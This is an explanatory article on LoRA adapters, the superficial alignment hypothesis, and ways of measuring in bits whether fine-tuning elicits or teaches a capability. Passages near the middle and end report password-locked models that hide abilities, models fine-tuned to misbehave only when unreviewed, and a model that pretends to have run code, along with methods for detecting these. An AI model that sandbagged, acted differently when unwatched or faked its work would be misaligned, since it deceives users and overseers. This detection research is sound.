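# Fine-tuning that unlocks latent capabilities, and what detaching an adapter leaves behind

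## Base weights, adapters and the difference between eliciting and teaching

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. How it responds to a given text depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning is further training of a working model on a narrower set of data or rewards. It often makes a model do something it did not do before, such as solve school arithmetic problems. The training may have drawn out an ability that the weights already supported, or it may have taught the model a new one. The difference matters especially when the fine-tuning is stored in an adapter, a removable part, because people can then remove it and see what is left.

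### How a model gets its weights

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the data. The training procedure goes through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Nobody specifies which skills the model should learn. Grammar, facts and some arithmetic appear because they help with the prediction. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for Olmo 3, a family of openly published models. The 7-billion-parameter version went through 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 150 billion of "mid-training", a shorter stage on more selective data. All later training for the whole family used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure.

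*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, lists those later stages as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference tuning (learning from pairs of answers, one better than the other), then reinforcement learning. SFT pairs each prompt with an example answer and raises the probability of that answer token by token. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, and only the data differ. The example answers can come from people, a search program or a stronger model.

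Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, needs no worked examples. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks each one by comparing its final number with the correct one or by running its code against tests, and the update makes the answers that passed more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually relied on a second network, trained on human preferences, to score the answers. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a check that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The method is limited because the check can only reward answers that the model itself has produced.

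### What an adapter adds and what detaching removes

Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites a model's weights, so the original is lost unless someone kept a copy. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that is trained while the original weights stay frozen. The frozen model is called the base model. It is usually the product of pretraining, though sometimes it has been through later stages as well. The most important kind of adapter here is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed at Microsoft in *LoRA*. It is now common in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

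Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes the result on. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Multiplying by A squeezes the input down to r numbers. Multiplying by B turns those r numbers back into a vector of full length, which the layer adds to Wx. Whatever the input, then, the adapter's contribution is a mixture of the same r directions, the columns of B. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model begins exactly where the base model stands. From then on only A and B change. (In practice a constant also scales BA. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptation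 for Foundation Models*, a review of the method, write it as α/r and note that adjusting α works much like adjusting the learning rate. It makes no difference to what follows.)

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A and B each have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries, so the adapter trains 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the number in the frozen matrix. For a d by d matrix at rank r, the share is 2r/d, so it shrinks as models get wider. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer and cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions and the shared base then take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

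Hu and colleagues guessed that a small adapter can be enough because the weight change a new task needs has a low "intrinsic rank". They found that rank one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. Low ranks also seem to be enough for reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA performs comparably to full fine-tuning even at minimal ranks. But an adapter's small size doesn't prove that it added nothing new. A model with 32 layers and four adapted matrices in each would have 8.4 million trained numbers at rank 8, which is enough to hold a good deal of new information.

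Detaching the adapter means running the model without BA. The layer computes Wx again, and W is unchanged because training never updated it. The same prompt under the same settings therefore gives the same outputs as before the adapter existed. Some operators first merge the adapter, storing W + BA as a single matrix so that the model runs no slower than the original. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged matrix still recovers W, and that adding a different product then switches the model to another task. All this assumes that W stayed frozen throughout training, which is not true of every set-up called an adapter.

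### Behaviour and capability

Detaching the adapter thus restores the old behaviour, meaning what the model does under ordinary prompts, whereas a capability is what somebody can get the model to do with a stated amount of resources. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow an old distinction between performance and competence from linguistics and cognitive science. They explain it with a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room, Kevin may get many vases wrong even though he still has that ability.

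A definition of capability has to limit the effort allowed to produce an answer, because otherwise it would exclude almost nothing. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. Given enough tries, it would print the correct answer to any question, but nobody would say it had the ability to answer. Language models have a milder form of the same problem because they give nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, as Li and Liu (2026) observe in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Asking whether an answer is possible in principle is therefore close to useless. Li and Liu instead ask what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training.

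Another definition of a capability does not depend on the resources needed to elicit it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) presents it alongside the usual definition, which is based on performance over some range of inputs. Under the alternative, a model has a capability for addition if it contains any circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a particular computation. This definition is probably closer to what people mean when they say that an ability is "still in there", but it is hard to apply because someone has to find the circuit, and nobody has done so for most abilities worth worrying about. Experimenters can at least measure the resources needed to elicit an ability.

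A latent capability is one that the weights support but that the model does not show under ordinary prompting. Researchers have created such capabilities on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability in full, and training on one locked ability sometimes unlocked others, even ones behind a different password. Latent capabilities also occur without anyone planting them. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited such abilities from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

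### Eliciting and teaching

Eliciting means getting a model to show a latent capability, whether by prompting it better, sampling more answers, changing its internal activations or training it. Teaching means adding new task information to the model's parameters through training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction in this form and stresses that both processes can start from exactly the same score.

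Suppose Kevin, who can recognize forged vases, is in a dark room with a colleague who has never looked at a vase. Neither can identify any forgeries. If each is given a lamp, Kevin sorts the vases correctly within minutes, but the colleague still can't. He needs a course in Chinese ceramics or a list of the right answers. Someone who had seen only their scores from the dark room could not have told the two men apart.

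A language model's ability can stay hidden simply because the model answers in the wrong form. Donoway and colleagues give the example "What is 2 + 2?", which could fairly be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If only "4" is marked correct, a model that tends to answer "a simple addition problem" will fail however well it adds, and one training example may be enough to show which answer is wanted. Most real fine-tuning probably mixes eliciting and teaching. An adapter trained on arithmetic may learn the answer format from the first few examples and the arithmetic from the rest.

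In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved copies of one model, OLMo-2, from different points in its original training and put each through the same reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic problems. Two of the copies were much like Kevin and his colleague. Both had 3.5% accuracy beforehand, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. This shows that the starting score is a poor guide to accuracy after training. It does not prove that the second copy already had the whole ability, since a reward for correct answers carries information about the task and may have taught part of it.

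The type of training is not much of a guide either. One might expect SFT to elicit, because it only imitates, and reinforcement learning to create, because it explores. Li and Liu argue that neither label settles the matter. SFT on answers from a stronger model can carry over something that the learner would never have produced. Reinforcement learning, for its part, usually includes a penalty for straying from the model it started from, and under that penalty the ideal result has a simple form:

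q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 22,000, which raises its probability to roughly 96%. On a benchmark that would look like a new skill, but the starting model would probably have produced the answer if sampled a few thousand times.

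Actual training only approximates the formula, and an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others. Still, the formula shows why the border between eliciting and teaching is gradual, because there is no natural cutoff between a chance of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in a billion billion. Li and Liu draw the line somewhat differently. Their "capability creation" includes cases in which search or tool use leads a model to solutions that ordinary sampling would miss, even where no outside teacher supplied them.

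Even where no clear line separates eliciting a capability from teaching it, we can state the recovery cost of a missing capability, which is the data, parameters, computation and access somebody needs to bring it back to a given level. Access matters because a person who can only type prompts has fewer options than one who holds the weights. Mao and colleagues define a closely related quantity, "reachability", as the best expected score that a given set of training procedures can attain from a given model within a fixed budget. Recovery cost is instead the smallest budget that attains a fixed score. Harding and Sharadin had already suggested the computation needed for fine-tuning as a natural proxy for how hard a capability is to elicit. They argue that a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model from the original, but that if very little computation was enough to produce the skill,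 this is indirect evidence that the original had it.

Donoway and colleagues, who propose a way to measure in bits the difference between eliciting and teaching, write that a latent capability may be open to people with little data and computing power, whereas one that has to be taught has a higher and more predictable barrier. The same difference determines what remains after an adapter is detached. If the adapter elicited a capability the base model already had, the base model still has it, and anyone who finds another way to elicit it will get the same result. If the adapter taught the capability, the information was in BA and left with it. In both cases W is unchanged, so recovering the capability from the base model alone takes as much effort as it did before the adapter existed, whether that is a handful of examples or months of work. Rerunning the old test won't distinguish the two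 cases, because the detached model scores zero again in both.

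## The superficial alignment hypothesis and how it was made measurable

If an adapter only elicits capabilities its base model already has, those capabilities remain in the model after the adapter is detached. Researchers have argued about whether most fine-tuning only elicits existing capabilities since at least 2023, when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here means the training that turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant, which most people now call post-training.

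### LIMA and URIAL

If alignment mostly teaches a style, as the hypothesis holds, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote 200 of the rest. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

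The fine-tuned model, LIMA, then answered 300 new prompts. Crowd workers rated its answers as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and in 65% against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, yet it could hold a coherent one, and adding 30 dialogues to the training set made it much better at this.

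These are good results for a thousand examples, but they come from open-ended requests, such as planning a trip, where the style of an answer matters a lot. Crowd workers' preferences on such requests are weak evidence about whether the model can do algebra.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no training. They first looked at what alignment changes token by token. They had an aligned model write an answer, then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each position and recorded how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. For Llama-2 7B and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

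This suggests that the two models contain much the same knowledge, but the base model's task was easier because at every step it was continuing text that the aligned model had already started well. A small share of changed tokens can also determine whether an answer is right. In a 200-token maths solution, 5% is ten tokens, and one of them may be a digit that the answer depends on.

Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. OpenAI models graded answers to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, while its official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The smaller Llama-2 model did slightly worse with URIAL than its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47. Lin and colleagues warned that coding and mathematics might still need fine-tuning.

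The URIAL prompt did less well on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-8B scored 5.75 with URIAL and 7.86 after its developers' fine-tuning. The gap was usually widest in the second turn, perhaps because URIAL's examples have only one turn.

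They also found that much of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues had sampled the answers. With the same settings (always take the most likely token, and penalise repetition), another version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. This means the prompt contributed less than it had seemed to, but it supports the hypothesis, since a base model that can follow instructions under better sampling settings must already have had most of the ability.

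### Objections from test scores and from the output layer

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced preferences with tests that have correct answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. If a few examples were enough, the scores should have levelled off early. Instead they kept rising, roughly as a power law:

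P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of training examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 5, doubling the data would raise the score by about 15%, however much data there was already. (Accuracy stops at 100%, so the fit has to break down somewhere.)

In one comparison, they trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using LIMA's own grading prompt, it preferred the first copy in 84.4% of cases and the second in 0.24%. GPT-4o evidently rated chatty wrong answers above terse correct ones, which is a serious problem for any claim about capability based on such preferences.

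Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors dropped off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was still learning to reason, or learning to apply reasoning it already had. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, which have very different implications for what the base model contains. If the model already had a reasoning skill but used it unreliably, training that made it more reliable would also reduce reasoning errors.

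Raghavendra and colleagues had better evidence that fine-tuning can add factual knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 100 news events from after March 2023, when its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy on two-step questions about those events rose from 12% to 37%, and the accuracy of a copy previously trained on multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. These results refute the hypothesis as they word it, that a model's knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", and they were describing what alignment usually does.

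In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to define "superficial" precisely. A language model's last step multiplies an internal vector h by an output matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything before that step and trained only a correction to the matrix, so that the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They trained ΔW to imitate the aligned model's token probabilities, which kept outside information to a minimum. They counted whatever the base model could gain this way as superficial, because none of the layers that combine information across the text had changed.

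In Llama-2 7B and 13B, correcting the base model with a new output layer removed unsafe and toxic answers as completely as full alignment had. In mathematics, it recovered an average of 58% of the gain from alignment. The 7B base model solved 3.7% of GSM8K, the corrected model 14.0%, and the chat model 23.0%. Arithmetic errors may account for the rest of the gap. On a problem about a bakery, the corrected model copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and got each subtotal right, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, where the chat model correctly got 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning needs deeper changes.

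The experiment is clean, but "superficial" can describe either where a change is made or how large it is. A language model takes its own output as input, so changing only the output layer can also change what the frozen layers compute. Once the new output layer has made the model begin with "To find the total cost", the frozen layers are processing different text. A change that has to be made in deeper layers may also still be small. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.5% on GSM8K with LoRA adapters on the middle layers only, compared with 28% with adapters on all layers. Adapters on just the top fifth or the bottom fifth of the layers did worse. The layers near the output seem to be a poor place to improve a model's arithmetic, whatever abilities the model already has.

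Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a more direct example. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements were true, including some that contained "not". Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly because they weren't using this information, and post-training corrected their answers. Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) to the upper layers of another, and found that the weights responsible for the correction were mainly in the middle layers. Chen's test would therefore have classified the correction as deep, even though it is close to a textbook case of eliciting.

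Post-training helped in some cases, but it made the models' answers less accurate on average when they judged whether a German text was by a human or an AI, although probes could still tell the two kinds of text apart.

### Task complexity

By 2025, the two sides were measuring different things. Supporters pointed to how few examples, parameters or prompt tokens a model needed, while critics pointed to scores that had not levelled off or to layers that had to change. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the source of the Olmo 3 token counts given earlier, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues proposed a common unit, the length of a computer program in bits.

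A task T, in their definition, consists of a set of inputs, a probability for each input and a rule that scores answers. For school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches δ:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

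This adapts an old idea, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The new version allows for many inputs and for imperfect answers. A program that solved 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the sums. But suppose the program may also use a trained model, whose weights θ don't count towards its length:

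C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ }

P may now need only a few instructions. The difference between the two quantities is the information the model holds about the task at that score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T, δ | θ) is at most b, meaning that b bits are enough to raise the score to δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable, with a small b and a high δ, to many complex tasks of practical interest. Without the requirement that tasks be complex, a task that a ten-line script could solve would count as support. The definition doesn't specify how small b or how high δ must be.

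Nobody can compute these minimum lengths exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs in Python and did not count the standard software libraries toward their length. Each of the usual ways of adapting a model yields its own program.

A prompt is the simplest case. The program contains some worked examples, puts them in front of each new question and runs the model. It stores the examples compactly using arithmetic coding, in which a token that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes very few bits to store.

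Fine-tuning on a subset of the data works in a similar way. The program holds compressed training examples and a short training loop. It unpacks a batch with the model as it currently stands, trains on that batch, and then uses the updated model to unpack the next one. As the model improves, later examples take fewer bits. (The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues starts from the same kind of running code.)

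The program stores an adapter as a list of numbers. At 16 bits each, the 8.4 million numbers in the rank-8 example from the previous section would take 134 million bits, or about 17 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a variant, Bayesian-LoRA, that reduces the total by learning how many directions and how much numerical precision each matrix needs.

### The measured lengths

They ran all these methods on the base models of Olmo 3 and on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and kept the best-scoring program at each length. Besides GSM8K, the tasks included English-to-French translation, graded by BLEU (overlap with reference translations, out of 100), and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as "do not use commas".

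| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
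| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

The first row is the most persuasive. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K, and 545 bytes raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Most of those bytes probably have nothing to do with mathematics. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the Python script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits, which would leave roughly 650 bits, or about 80 bytes, for the examples. Nobody could fit a method for solving word problems into that space, so the ability must have been in the weights.

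A control with untrained networks supports this. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to an Olmo 3 7B with random weights, the best GSM8K score they reached was 1.1%.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training subsets at medium lengths, and adapters only at the longest. An adapter is thus a rather inefficient way to store information. Its file size sets an upper limit on the information it adds, but the actual amount can be far smaller.

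The SmolLM3 figure deserves more suspicion than it gets. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 50 billion bits, so the "program" at that point is evidently a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But that copy was trained on a dataset that compresses to only about 30 million bits. A program containing the dataset, the training settings and the random seed could in principle rebuild the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. SmolLM3 probably does need a longer program than Olmo 3 to reach its best score, but it is hard to believe it needs gigabytes.

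Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on post-trained versions of the two smaller models. The best scores rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, but the program length needed to reach them changed much more. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the post-trained models' scores. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training mostly shortens the program needed to reach it.

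### How well this answers the critics

The reply to Raghavendra and colleagues is that a hypothesis about short programs doesn't require scores to level off. A model may need only a few hundred bytes to reach 72% and a hundred times as many to gain the next few points, as in the first two rows of the table.

This is partly fair, but it concedes the critics' finding and changes the claim. The original hypothesis led people to expect that a small set of examples would be enough. The new one allows any amount of further improvement from any amount of further data, and since it sets no values for b and δ, no single measurement could refute it. It does provide a curve for each model and task, with points that other people can check.

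For the 32-billion-parameter model, programs longer than 151 kilobytes did not substantially improve on 78.4%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that going higher may take considerably more information, but the model may also have already gained all it could from their training data.

Their reply to Chen and colleagues is stronger. They trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B and found that the resulting programs were longer and scored lower than those from other methods. The length is expected, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, an output matrix has about 410 million entries, nearly fifty times as many as the adapter in the example above. A change confined to the last layer can therefore still be large. Chen's result, that the output layer alone cannot deliver the full gain in mathematics, still holds as a finding about where the change has to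 happen, but it doesn't show that the change contains much information. The bit count is a better measure of that.

A short program still doesn't prove that a capability was latent. The name of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 takes only a few dozen bits to encode, but a model whose pretraining stopped earlier cannot have known it. The argument from length works for broad skills because the program is obviously too small to contain them. With a single fact, a password or a short list of names, a tiny update may be teaching the model something it didn't know.

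### Limits of the estimates

Every measured length is an upper limit, because shorter programs may exist. Finding one would only strengthen the case for the basic hypothesis. But the comparison between pretrained and post-trained models uses upper limits for both, so a much shorter program for the pretrained model would shrink the reported collapse in length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried and failed to shorten their programs by combining training subsets with a few learned parameters, but they don't claim that this shows their estimates are tight.

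Nobody can measure the complexity of a task without any model, since that would require finding the shortest program that does, for example, school mathematics from scratch. The definition requires the tasks to be complex, and for now only common sense supports the assumption that they are. So researchers can measure how much information a model still lacks about a task, but not yet how much it already has.

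Another problem is that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included the training material for GSM8K and IFEval, the two tasks where the collapse appears. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say this could partly explain the collapse, so they also tested translation and a sentence-inference task. Some of the missing bits may have moved from the program into the weights, in which case post-training taught the models part of what the tasks require. The comparison also probably reflects more than post-training, because the pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training. For SmolLM3, the stages in between used 3.2 trillion tokens.

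Finally, a program's length doesn't measure the work needed to find it. A ten-digit combination takes about 33 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't have it may need billions of tries to open the safe. The prompts and training subsets here were fairly easy to find, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues had 395,000 maths examples with answers and mainly varied how many they used. The longer programs contained adapters trained on the whole set, and none of that training counts towards their length. Low task complexity therefore doesn't limit how much work it could take to recover the capability without such data, including for someone who has only the base model after the adapter is gone.

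## How little information an update needs

The programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured could use prompts, data or trained parameters. Other researchers have used only fine-tuning and shrunk the update until it no longer improved the model. The reasoning is the same as with short programs, but there are several ways to measure an update's size, and their results sometimes differ.

### Counting trained parameters

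The simplest is to count the numbers that training may change. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and recorded how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning they recovered:

recovered share = (score with n parameters − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

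Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes. A random seed can regenerate the choice of which parameters to train, so that choice doesn't need to be stored. By comparison, the rank-8 adapter in the earlier example has 8.4 million parameters.

A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relation between the number of parameters and the share of the gap they recover. This held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the parameter count, the last few percent require by far the most parameters. For example, if 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, recovering 99% would take about 130,000.

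These counts are upper limits, since well-chosen parameters might do better than random ones. The recovered share also doesn't show what the gap consists of. If full fine-tuning mostly taught the model where to put its answer, ten parameters that recover half the gap may have done so by teaching it the same thing.

Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters can also distinguish two models that behave alike, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They were looking for hidden tendencies rather than hidden skills. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, each to misbehave in one way, such as leaving out obvious dangers, but only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish these copies from harmless controls. The team then fine-tuned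 each copy and its control on 450 overt examples of the bad behaviour, updating a random 5% of the parameters. In all five cases, the copy with the hidden tendency picked up the behaviour more fully than its control.

The method worked only when an intermediate number of parameters were trained. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with all of them, the controls learned the behaviour too. Unrestricted fine-tuning is therefore a poor test for latent capabilities, because it can teach new behaviour as well as elicit existing behaviour.

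Kane and colleagues also tested a tendency that nobody had planted. An earlier search over prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of an adapter brought the pretence to 64% of the level reached with the whole adapter, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The method requires examples of the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it raises false alarms.

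### Excess description length

A parameter count only measures the size of the container. Excess description length, or EDL, which Donoway and colleagues defined in their 2026 paper, estimates how much useful information training put into it. As in the compression of examples earlier, a correct answer to which the model gave probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits. To calculate EDL, they take the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it and subtract the average loss L of the finished model on new examples:

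EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before its update. The sum ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ is the length of the training answers in the running code described earlier. Encoding the answers to n new questions with the finished model would take about nL bits. The difference between these two lengths is the information in the training answers that now helps with new questions.

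Suppose a model's loss starts at 2 bits and ends at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. If the whole drop comes after the first example, only that example's loss is above the final loss, and EDL is 1.8 bits. If the loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000 examples, the average excess is 0.9 bits and EDL is about 900 bits. Both models start and end with the same loss, but the second took in 500 times as much information.

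A single example can be enough if it only has to show which kind of answer is wanted, as with "What is 2 + 2?". Choosing among eight equally plausible interpretations of a task takes three bits of information.

EDL depends heavily on the training procedure. A learning rate that is too low raises EDL by spreading the same improvement over more examples, which can make a latent ability look taught. Batching also raises EDL, because the model is usually updated only once per batch and every example in the first batch counts at the starting loss. With batches of 64, even the instant drop above would register as 64 × 1.8 = 115 bits. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks, so a single EDL figure isn't enough to tell whether an ability was latent.

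### Two patterns and a test of prior knowledge

How EDL changes as the training set grows is more informative. The table shows the same two imaginary models, each trained on sets of different sizes, with EDL divided by the number of examples.

| Training examples | Bits per example, sudden drop | Bits per example, gradual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.9 |
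| 10,000 | 0.00018 | 0.09 |

With a sudden drop, every example after the first is redundant, so the figure can only fall. If the drop is gradual, a small training set hardly improves the finished model, so little of what the set contained counts as absorbed. In that case, the figure rises until the model has learned the task and then falls. Donoway and colleagues expect the rise to be especially clear in tasks that need many separate pieces of knowledge. If a task has 100 equally common concepts, it takes about 520 random examples on average to cover them all.

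*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports both patterns in real models. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, in many cases only a few bits from one example. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues outline these companion experiments in their theoretical paper and say the models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion.

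The most convincing experiments changed what a model already knew. When the researchers first taught it a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, a task that had shown the teaching pattern switched to the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In another control, they shuffled the labels at random and EDL fell to nearly zero, so it wasn't simply measuring the amount of training. The multiplication test is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference, but that knowledge was recent and closely related to the task. Skills picked up from scattered examples during pretraining may be harder to elicit.

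Learning the answer format can look like elicitation. Suppose each training answer has nine tokens of fixed wording, such as "The answer is", and one token with the number. The model starts with a loss of 2 bits on each fixed token and 6 on the number, 24 bits in all. If it learns the wording from one example, the loss falls by three quarters, to the 6 bits for the number. A drop that fast suggests the model could already do the arithmetic, but it has learned only the wording. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or converting all answers to one format first.

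EDL also leaves out information that doesn't help with new examples. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter trained on random token sequences stored at least 2 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that rate, an adapter with 8.4 million parameters could hold about 2 megabytes. Apart from the general statistics of random text, none of this would count towards EDL, because memorising one random sequence doesn't help to predict the next. An adapter trained on a list of customers could likewise have a very low EDL, yet detaching the adapter would remove the list.

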